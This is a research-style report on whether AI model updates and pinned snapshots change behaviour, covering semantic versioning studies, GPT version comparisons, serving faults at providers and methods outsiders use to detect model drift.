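Testing before every update takes work, and some deployers have only one programmer. In *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025) at IBM Japan expect a change of model to require as much work on prompts as building the original application did, though they did not measure this. Most of the work comes from changing the model, so the prompts would still need fixing without tests, but users would be the ones to discover the problems.

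Large customers have more money for testing and more time to do it. According to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026), a small group of customers could try Claude Opus 4.6 on their own workloads days before its public release.

A small test set can catch large failures. Commey recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change. In one of Commey's experiments, adding some general rules to the prompt cut a Qwen model's passes on a document-based task from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30. Chance would almost never produce a gap that wide, so running 30 cases once on each version was enough to reveal it. The same 30 cases would usually miss a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%.

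The type of check affects the cost even more than the number of cases does. Commey roughly estimates that 1,000 answers cost about one cent to grade if a program looks for an exact match, $10 to $50 if a model grades them, and over $1,000 if people do. Zhou advises teams to start with the behaviour that could do the most harm. A small team could therefore write cheap automatic checks for whatever its own software depends on, and have people read only the few answers that could hurt someone. The company with the spreadsheet could have stopped the update with a few lines of code that count the bullets in each summary.

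## Do version numbers tell users what will break?

A deployer could skip much of this testing if version numbers reliably showed which updates were safe. Semantic versioning is meant to make this possible by allowing breaking changes only when the MAJOR number changes. Researchers have checked whether package releases follow that rule, and more recently have measured what happens when a provider replaces one model with the next.

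### Breaking changes in Java libraries

Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017), in *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository*, studied a July 2011 snapshot of Maven Central, the main public registry for packages written in the Java programming language. They used a tool that compares successive releases of a package and lists changes to its interface, meaning the functions and data types other programs can use. They counted a change as breaking if a program built with the old release could no longer connect to the new one, for example because a function had been removed.

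Of the 80,589 releases, 30.0% contained at least one breaking change, and the version number was a poor guide to which ones. Breaking changes were equally common in MAJOR and MINOR releases, at just under 36% of each, and even 24% of PATCH releases had one.

Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Bad?*, repeated the study with seven more years of data and came to a more favourable conclusion.

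| Type of release | Releases with a breaking change, original study | Releases with a breaking change, replication | Dependent projects that would break, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAJOR | 35.8% | 61.8% | 11.7% |
| MINOR | 35.7% | 37.9% | 7.8% |
| PATCH | 23.8% | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| Below 1.0.0 | not measured | 26.7% | 16.8% |

Part of the difference comes from the method. Ochoa and colleagues used a more accurate tool, left out packages that no outside project used (88% of the later data), and ignored parts of an interface that the author had marked as unstable. When they applied this method to the 2011 data, the share of MAJOR releases that broke something doubled to 73%, so a new MAJOR number was a better warning than it had first seemed. But the share for MINOR and PATCH releases together hardly changed, from 29.0% in the original study to 30.5%. It fell to 20.1% only when they added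 the later years, which suggests that package authors have become more careful. The yearly share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

Ochoa and colleagues report that 83.4% of upgrades complied with semantic versioning. They count every MAJOR release and every release below 1.0.0 as compliant, because the rules allow those to break anything. One in five MINOR and PATCH releases contained a breaking change, which matters more to a project whose ranges accept those releases.

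Most of these changes did no harm, because they affected functions that no dependent project used. In a random sample, only 7.9% of dependent projects would have broken on moving to the next release. The version number was a weak signal of which releases would break a project. About 12% of projects would have broken after a MAJOR release, compared with about 5% after a PATCH release.

### Changes in behaviour that reached npm users

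Both Java studies checked only interfaces, so they couldn't detect changes where a function keeps its name, inputs and output type but does something different. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls these behavioural breaking changes and describes four main forms: changes to what a function returns, how it treats certain options, its default values or how it handles errors.

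Running the software can reveal breaking changes. Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2021), in *I depended on you and you broke me*, took a random sample of 384 npm packages and ran each package's own tests on every release for which a dependency had changed. They deleted any lock files first, so npm applied the version ranges throughout the dependency tree. Of the 3,230 releases they tested, 1,276 failed. They inspected every failure by hand and traced 450, or 13.9% of the releases tested, to a change in a dependency.

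Those failures came from 64 separate cases. The breaking change arrived in a MINOR release in 28 of them and in a PATCH release in another 28, about 44% each. Kong and colleagues cite 44% as the total for both types, but the combined share is 87.5%. Venturini and colleagues set out to study the updates that semantic versioning classes as safe, so this doesn't mean that MINOR and PATCH releases are riskier than MAJOR ones.

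A single dependency posed little risk. Only 51 of 1,909 dependencies caused a failure, and 47 of those did so in just one release. But a package can have hundreds of dependencies, and in 58% of cases the change was in a transitive one. The true numbers are probably higher, since tests miss some breaking changes. When Kong and colleagues ran regression tests on breaking changes that package authors had documented, the tests missed 19%.

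Changes to how a feature worked caused 25 of the 64 cases, while renamed functions caused only two. In one case, `terser`, a package that compresses JavaScript code, began putting an extra pair of parentheses around certain functions in version 4.3.0. The compressed code still did the same thing, but another package's test checked for the old text and failed.

It is debatable whether `terser`'s developers broke their promise or the other package's developers relied on something they shouldn't have. Venturini and colleagues write that they couldn't settle such questions at the scale of their study, because packages rarely come with a formal specification of how they should behave.

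### Gains and losses across three GPT models

Model providers use version numbers too. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists versioned names at all nine providers it covers, under the heading "Pinned Identifiers Without Behavioral Guarantees". Users therefore have to find out for themselves what a new version changes. Xu and Wu (2026) did so in unusual detail in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*.

The researchers sent the same 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model's name in the requests. They asked each model every question 50 times between 30 July and 13 August 2026, which produced 135,000 answers. Of the 900 questions, 500 tested graduate-level knowledge, 100 were olympiad mathematics problems, and 300 were prompts with precise instructions about the form of the answer.

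A question counted as reliably better or worse only if it met two conditions:

- The share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points, or ten of the 50 runs.
- The change was statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, with a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5% within each comparison.

The second condition is the stricter one. Because of the correction, a drop from 45 correct answers to 35 would not have counted.

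Xu and Wu then checked whether their rule could count random variation as change. For each question, they pooled the 100 results from two models, divided them at random into two groups of 50, and applied the procedure again. Any difference between these groups must be due to chance. They repeated this 1,000 times for each comparison. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no question counted as changed, so the changes in the table below are very unlikely to be due to chance.

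| Change of model | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
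| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. The average rose most in mathematics, by 7.3 points, but results still got reliably worse on 6.0% of the problems. On the instruction test, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 overall but did reliably worse on 25 of the 300 prompts. A deployer that accepted an update whenever the average rose would have accepted six of these nine changes, each of which worsened results on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions.

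Asking each question once would have missed most of these losses. Across the nine comparisons, answers to a question got reliably worse in 202 cases. When Xu and Wu picked one answer at random from each model, the answer went from correct to incorrect in only 87 of those cases. It also went from correct to incorrect in 88 cases where the answers had not reliably got worse.

The percentages don't apply to every product. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes fail, because a question that every model always answers correctly can't show differences between them. They rejected several well-known tests, including MMLU-Pro, for having too few informative questions. A product whose requests are easy for all three models would probably see fewer changes. The study also covers only models from OpenAI, which has since released the GPT-6 family.

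### One release with different effects on different deployers

These figures also show why no single label could describe the move to GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the average scores from Xu and Wu's tests and five hypothetical deployers, each of which depends on one of those scores.

| What the deployer needs | Current model | Current score | Score with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | GPT-5.5 | 65.7% | 67.1% |
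| Correct solutions to hard mathematics problems | GPT-5.5 | 53.0% | 48.9% |
| Correct solutions to hard mathematics problems | GPT-5.4 | 45.7% | 48.9% |
| Output in exactly the requested form, for a program to read | GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| Output in roughly the requested form, for a person to read | GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 69.8% |

The last two rows come from the same instruction test answers, scored strictly and loosely. Loose scoring overlooks certain differences in surface formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower under loose scoring. Out of 15,000 answers from each model, the number of wrong answers rose only from 4,528 to 4,534, while the number that failed only on formatting rose from 771 to 1,352.

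Someone reading those answers on a screen might not have noticed any difference, but a company whose software copies bullet points into a spreadsheet could have seen that software fail more often, even though the model interpreted its requests as accurately as before.

The two mathematics rows show that an update's effect also depends on which model the deployer currently uses. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on these problems than GPT-5.4 but worse than GPT-5.5. Version ranges rely on compatibility carrying over from one release to the next. If `dates` 1.3.0 is compatible with 1.2.3, and 1.4.0 is compatible with 1.3.0, then 1.4.0 should be compatible with 1.2.3. With models, a deployer can't work out the combined effect of two updates by adding up their separate effects.

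Costs also fell on one test and rose on another. Providers charge by the token (a short piece of text), and GPT-5.6 Sol used 12% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 on the knowledge questions but 36% more on the instruction test.

### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

Xu and Wu's questions have checkable answers, and the instruction test has precisely stated requirements. Most products also depend on requirements that nobody has stated. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether updates affect these unstated requirements differently from stated ones.

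They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. A travel adviser, for example, might need to warn about the weather or remind people to check whether they need a visa. They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's requirements and left out the other ten. They rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared equally often, which let them compare how well a model met the same requirement with and without an instruction.

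In 41.1% of cases, models met a requirement at least 98% of the time without being told about it, and they were especially good at guessing preferences about format. But these guesses were less stable when the model changed. Yang and colleagues compared three dated snapshots of GPT-4o with one another and did the same for three versions of Llama 3, a model from Meta with downloadable weights. Performance fell in 22.9% of all cases. It fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones.

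Even snapshots with the same product name can behave differently. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May snapshot to produce skimmable text, and 14% less likely to mention customer support, when the prompt didn't ask for either. A developer who saw only the name "GPT-4o" would have had no reason to expect these changes.

Stating every requirement, the obvious remedy, can make models follow instructions less well. When Yang and colleagues added instructions, performance dropped by as much as 19%. They tested only models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

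The wording of a prompt can determine whether an update helps. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared models' grades of how well a passage answers a search query with people's grades. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement on one set of queries fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with a prompt that asked for the grade directly, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with a prompt that split the judgement into a series of smaller questions. Ma and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in GPT-3.5 models three years earlier, so it is not limited to old models.

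Yu and colleagues also found a little support for using version numbers to predict what will break. With the direct prompt, 28.0% of all judgements went from right to wrong in the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, compared with 2.3% in the move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. But the figure was only 4.8% for the move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, a much bigger numerical step than 3.7 to 3.8. A deployer that used the size of the step as a guide would sometimes have been right, but could not have known in which cases.

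### Why compatibility is harder to define for a model

Semantic versioning requires a declared interface, which a package's author can use to check whether a new release is compatible and which users can also consult. The author may still make mistakes, and users may rely on undeclared details, as the `terser` case shows.

Providers declare such an interface only for the format of requests and responses, so the nearest thing to a specification of an answer's content is the deployer's own prompt. That prompt is incomplete because of how people write it. Yang and colleagues describe developers starting with a short prompt, looking for unwanted behaviour and adding an instruction each time they see some. The finished prompt therefore mostly covers past problems. It leaves out what the model did well from the start, because that needed no instruction, and an update is more likely to disturb this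 unspecified behaviour.

Software and models also differ in how far a change spreads. When an author edits one function in a package, programs that don't use that function are usually unaffected, which is why so few dependent projects in Ochoa and colleagues' sample would have broken. A model uses the same weights to summarise a complaint and to solve an equation, so new training that improves one can alter the other. The provider therefore can't give deployers a list of affected parts that would let them rule out an effect on their own use.

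### What a behavioural version number would need

When people number models, they follow no common rule. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models on Hugging Face, a website where people publish models for others to download. Only 6.64% had a version in their name, and a sample of 384 names followed 148 different patterns. Changes to weights made up 40.87% of the recorded file changes, but almost none of these weight changes were reflected in the model's name. New major versions had more changes on average than new minor versions (31 compared with 10), but the researchers concluded that people often chose between the two arbitrarily.

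A stricter convention could tie the number to test results. Suppose that OpenAI had declared Xu and Wu's three tests to be its interface and promised to raise the MAJOR number whenever a model got worse on them. It would have needed to define "worse", and neither of the obvious definitions works well:

- If one reliably worse question is enough, both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are MAJOR releases. Nearly every future model would be one too, so the number would tell users nothing.
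- If the average on one of the tests has to fall, GPT-5.5 is a MINOR release, although 56 of the 900 questions got reliably worse. GPT-5.6 Sol is a MAJOR release, even for deployers who only ask knowledge questions and would have gained from it.

A separate score for each type of task would be more useful than one number. With GPT-5.6 Sol, deployers who needed exact formatting would have had a warning, and the others would have had no cause for alarm. The scores still wouldn't cover tasks the provider hadn't thought to test, and they would be less informative about untested tasks if the provider trained its models to do well on the published tests.

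A behavioural fingerprint can be used without defining "worse". In the method described in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), someone outside the provider sends a model a set of test requests and stores a compact summary of its responses. Other people can later compare new responses with that summary to judge whether they are using the same model. The comparison never gives certainty, but confidence grows with the number of requests. Some of the requests should stay private, because a provider could adapt its model to keep giving the expected responses to public ones.

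A fingerprint therefore does roughly the same job as npm's integrity hash, with less certainty. It can show that a model has changed, but a deployer still has to find out whether the change affects its product.

Providers could also try to make updates less disruptive. In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues proposed a method called MUSCLE. According to Xu and Wu, it uses "compatibility-aware training" to reduce the number of answers that go from right to wrong when a new model replaces an old one. If a provider could make these new errors rare enough, it could promise something closer to a MINOR release. For a hosted model, only the provider can do this training, and it would need to know which of the old model's behaviours its customers want to keep.

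*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that a model's identifier doesn't show whether an update is compatible with a particular set of inputs, and calls for "negotiated versioning contracts" to help address this. Under such a contract, a deployer might give the provider its own tests, and the provider might report how each new snapshot performed on them before release. The results would apply only to that deployer. The company with the spreadsheet would learn that the bullet points had gone, while a customer that had asked for plainer answers could learn that the same snapshot was an improvement.

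## Does a pinned model keep behaving the same?

Test results for a snapshot apply only while it behaves as it did during the test. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID but not a fixed serving stack, and it warns that updates to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling code occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. It tells customers that if a previously stable ID behaves unexpectedly, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. To find out how much these updates matter, researchers have to compare the same snapshot at different times and rule out other causes of any difference.

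### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found three separate faults in its infrastructure and described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

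FAUN.dev reported that the routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its machines made the fault worse by sending more short requests to servers meant for inputs of up to a million tokens. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

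Specifying a snapshot would not have helped, because the fault changed which server responded, not which model the customer had requested. The customer's choice of seller mattered far more. Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms (InfoQ, 2025), so the same weights can depend on different serving software in different places.

A deployer who tested the model during the fault could also have missed it. If requests were misrouted at random, 50 test requests in early August had only about a one in three chance of including at least one that went to a wrong server. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. It also said, in a passage quoted by Willison, that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

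Complaints about a model can stem from changes in the tool built around it rather than in its serving stack. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a later episode in which Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three changes made to the tool in March and April 2026. The API and the weights had not changed, so a deployer that called the same models directly would not have seen the decline in quality.

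### How much an unchanged model varies

A model can give different answers to the same request even when nobody has changed anything. Ayyagari (2026) measured this for models acting as graders in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. Ayyagari set the temperature to zero and had four models judge which of two stored answers to a question was better, repeating every judgement ten times.

The main measure was the flip rate, the share of pairs of runs in which the verdict differs. If a grader prefers answer A in eight runs and answer B in two, 16 of the 45 possible pairs differ, so the flip rate is 36%. On Arena-Hard, a test of 500 user questions, the average flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

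Most verdicts were the same in every run. In the cases where Gemini's verdict did change, two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time. This hardly affected its ranking of the ten models, and its top one, top three and top five were the same in every run. The two Sonnet graders were less consistent, and their top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

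The main experiment used the cloud platform's short model names instead of dated ones, but the version the platform reported for each grader never changed. Ayyagari tested only one platform and did not establish the cause. The most likely explanation is batching, in which a server processes many customers' requests together. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different total. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer.

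The same model can give different answers by chance, so one answer in May and a different one in June are not evidence that the model changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first running a "null test", which compares two samples from the same model to measure how much they differ by chance. A researcher who finds no change should also state how large a change the test could have missed.

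The timing of the samples matters too. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) warns that if a model's performance varies over the day or week, averaging many runs can mix different periods, so the result depends on when the researcher collected them. A fair comparison between two dates would sample the model at the same hours and on the same days of the week. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, treats the serving date, like the model version, as part of the system being measured.

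### One GPT-4.1 snapshot a year apart

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of model behaviour under an unchanged snapshot name. Facchini asked models to act as venture capital investors and decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. Every request described the same start-up, but the founder's name and university varied. Each model assessed 216 founder profiles 25 times each, for a total of 5,400 requests per run.

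Facchini audited four models in this way on 14 September 2025. A year later, two had been retired and the host had withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit. Only `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` was still available under its old name. Facchini retested it on 14 September 2026, and again on 18 October to see how much its behaviour changed in five weeks.

The table shows how each feature of the founder affected the amount invested. Each effect is a standardised difference, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the amounts. A positive number means the group named first received more.

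| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite and non-elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female and male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French and White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese and White American name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish and White American name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx and White American name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
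| Roma and White American name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese and US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British and US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The model still favoured founders from elite universities in 2026, but the average advantage had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000. The advantage for French names had disappeared, and the penalties for Chinese and British universities had shrunk by more than half. For four of the nine comparisons, including elite education and French names, the change over the year was at least four times as large as the change over the next five weeks. For three others, including gender, the two changes were similar in size.

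The whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, since a joint difference this large would occur about once in 200 times if nothing had changed. But it's unclear which individual effects changed. The study used only 36 founder names, and no single change remained significant after accounting for the small number of names and the nine effects tested. The study also had only one run from 2025, so it couldn't measure how much the model varied from day to day at that time. The day of the week doesn't seem to explain the result. The 2025 run was on a Sunday and the next was on a Monday, but the October run was also on a Sunday and its results resembled Monday's.

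A change in the prompt can't explain it either, because the stored prompt files from the two years are identical byte for byte. But the only evidence that the 2025 answers came from this snapshot is that the code of Facchini's program requested it. The program did not save the model name that OpenAI returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far.

A change on OpenAI's side is therefore the most plausible cause, though the study can't show what kind. According to OpenAI's documentation, as cited by Facchini, the company changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, and this can alter the output of the same model. No document records such a change in the relevant period. An outside observer could not have distinguished it from OpenAI serving different weights under the old name.

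Facchini also repeated the September 2026 test on other models after five weeks. DeepSeek and Mistral models showed no change that remained significant after statistical correction. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite founders fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of the September run, so Facchini attributed the fall to general instability. Claude Fable 5.1's preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and this change remained significant after correction. During its October run, the first fifth of the requests took 48 minutes and the other four fifths took 18, which suggests that serving conditions changed partway through. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so ordinary variation between runs could still explain the changes.

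### What providers promise about changes and notice

These findings matter most when people rely on an old test result. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. Facchini reviewed the documents of five model providers and one hosting company and found that the notice they give before retiring a model ranged from none to six months. A provider can therefore give proper notice and still retire a model while its audit is valid.

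Providers don't always keep to those periods. Mistral gave three months' notice for `mistral-large-2411` instead of the six it had stated, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.1. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same or that the provider would announce changes. Anthropic's 60-day commitment, for instance, is in its documentation, not its commercial terms, so the company can edit it.

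Providers publish dates for retirements and redirections, but rarely for changes to the serving stack. The one exception the review found was on 1 July 2026, when Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and said that the weights had not changed. A deployer could have rerun its tests that day, but with an undated change it would first have to notice a change in behaviour.

### Shorter comparisons with mixed results

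*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports that the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` appeared to change completely within weeks. The model graded the work of an AI agent that could choose among 11 ways of answering, such as working step by step or using analogies. The agent learned to favour the ways that won. Liu then measured how strongly preferences learned on one kind of task affected what the agent learned on another. A score of zero means no effect, and Liu called anything above 0.5 strong.

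In May 2026, eight runs gave scores from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, eight more runs of the same procedure all gave exactly zero. Even with so few runs, chance can't plausibly explain this difference. Liu concluded that OpenAI must have silently updated the model.

The later results count against that conclusion. Liu had sent the requests through a reseller called api2d, which could have changed something without OpenAI's involvement. On 27 June, Liu requested the same snapshot through a different intermediary, and five runs averaged 1.25. If OpenAI had caused the June result, it would have had to change the model and change it back within weeks. A fault at the reseller or in Liu's program is at least as likely. For example, if no usable verdicts had reached the agent, its preferences would never have changed and every score would have been exactly zero.

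Other researchers looked for drift and didn't find it. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) tested the snapshot `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05` on the same 164 programming tasks in April and May and again in August. The success rate was 93% the first time and 92% the second, and four tasks had a different result. These results are consistent with no change, but also with a fall of up to four percentage points. The model solved nearly all the tasks both times, so the test would have missed changes that affected only harder problems.

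In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had GPT-4o-mini decide what compensation customers should receive for complaints, then repeated some of the decisions shortly after 19 October. The new decisions matched the old ones in 97.2% of cases, and the average remedy was the same. Priest also checked a second system, Jev. Its new scores differed from its old ones by 0.020 on average, no more than the usual difference of 0.021 between two scorings of the same text.

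The studies that found drift and those that did not may both be right. A slight change in a model often leaves its answer to a programming task correct, but it can shift the average of its answers on how much to invest in a start-up, a question with no right answer. Deployers that use a model for such judgements probably have more reason to repeat their tests.

### Studies that compared different versions

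The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in mathematics, code and answers to sensitive questions. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that these were openly different versions. The study therefore shows what could happen when an alias moves from one version to the next, but doesn't test whether a pinned model changes.

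Later papers have cited the study by Chen and colleagues as stronger evidence of drift in pinned models than it is. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) credits them with finding changes "that were not accompanied by version-string changes". Facchini likewise describes the study as showing differences in how "the same model" handled its tasks. Chen and colleagues also asked the same version questions twice, and according to Kaplan its answers differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Those figures measure noise in the comparison rather than drift.

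A similar doubt affects *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which tracked how well GPT models predicted properties of materials over 18 months. The largest jump happened within a day, and the paper attributes it to a change of endpoint on 20 November 2024. The third GPT-4o snapshot has the same date, so the researchers may have been using a model name that was switched to the new snapshot.

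Kaplan describes a clearer case. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. But they used an API name that the provider could point at updated versions. A deployer could have avoided that kind of change by specifying a snapshot, if one was available.

### How outsiders can detect a real change

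Since single answers vary, outsiders have to compare how often a model gives each possible response. Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to do this using log probabilities. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could choose. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which give much more information than the chosen token alone.

The method works as follows:

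1. Send the model the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the leading candidates. Repeat this several times.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average each token's log probability for each date, and take the absolute difference between the two averages.
4. Average those differences over all the tokens. The result is the test statistic, *S*.

Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.7, −1.5 and −2.9 in the first week and −0.8, −1.9 and −2.8 in the second. The differences are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, so *S* is 0.2. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffle the samples, as Xu and Wu did with their test answers, and calculate *S* for many random pairs of groups. If *S* rarely reaches 0.2 for the random pairs, the model or its serving stack has probably changed.

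The researchers tested the method on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small models, and it could detect a single step of further training. Checking one model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two alternatives they tried. Both need longer answers or many more questions, and neither was as good at telling changed models from unchanged ones.

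Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one company) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes.

| Company serving the model | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Seven other companies | 152 | 31.5 | 34 |

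The result for OpenAI is the best evidence that a hosted snapshot can stay stable for months. One of OpenAI's 19 endpoints, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, showed no change between June and December 2025. However, to avoid false alarms, the researchers counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual level, so they could have missed smaller changes. The monitoring also ended in 2025, so it doesn't cover most of the year between Facchini's two GPT-4.1 tests.

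Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with publicly available weights. The companies hosting them averaged about one change per endpoint per year. A host can alter how such a model runs, even though users might expect it to stay the same because anyone can download a fixed copy. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. One of those two, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

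The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and some changes it detects may not matter to users. It also works only where the API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did so. A provider could also recognise the test request and treat it differently. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API.

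Where log probabilities aren't available, outsiders can compare the text. *You've Changed* (2025) measures linguistic features of many answers from each date and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of answers had fewer than 100 words in May and 65% did in June, the gap at that length would be 25 percentage points. The test gives the probability that chance would produce a gap that large. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tries to reduce the cost by examining only the first token of each answer.

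A deployer could run one of these methods every hour and repeat its own, more expensive tests only when the method flagged a possible change.

### What providers let outsiders verify

Outsiders need such methods because they cannot directly check what a provider is running. *Silent Updates* assessed this by scoring nine model providers on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary API access. On average, providers earned 44% of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

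| What the provider offers | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Public release notes | 8 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that users can pin | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots its aliases point to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to match an API response to the safety report for that model | 0 |

Customers can't always tell whether published safety results apply to the snapshot they have pinned. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but customers request dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the report doesn't say which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to making this clear. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, although some of the results on dangerous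 capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions.

Even if the model name returned with an answer matches the pinned snapshot, that doesn't prove the snapshot produced the answer. The provider supplies the name, and customers can't inspect the weights, hidden instructions or classifiers behind it. In principle, a provider could attach a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, but a system cited by Chauvin and colleagues takes several minutes to do this for a fairly small model. Six of the nine providers also have terms that restrict or could discourage benchmarking, which makes independent checks legally risky.

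The scorecard wrongly gives `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias that resolves to a dated snapshot. Anthropic states that this name is the snapshot itself, and a later passage of *Silent Updates* also describes the names of the 4.6 generation as fixed. The error doesn't affect the main finding, because no provider offers a way to verify what it serves under either kind of name.

The same study found that one model can behave differently depending on who serves it. Microsoft by default applies content filters that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI discloses that it runs OpenAI's downloadable model `gpt-oss-120b` in a compressed number format called MXFP4, while Groq, which also hosts the model, doesn't disclose its format. A deployer that changes hosts should repeat its tests even if the model's name stays the same.

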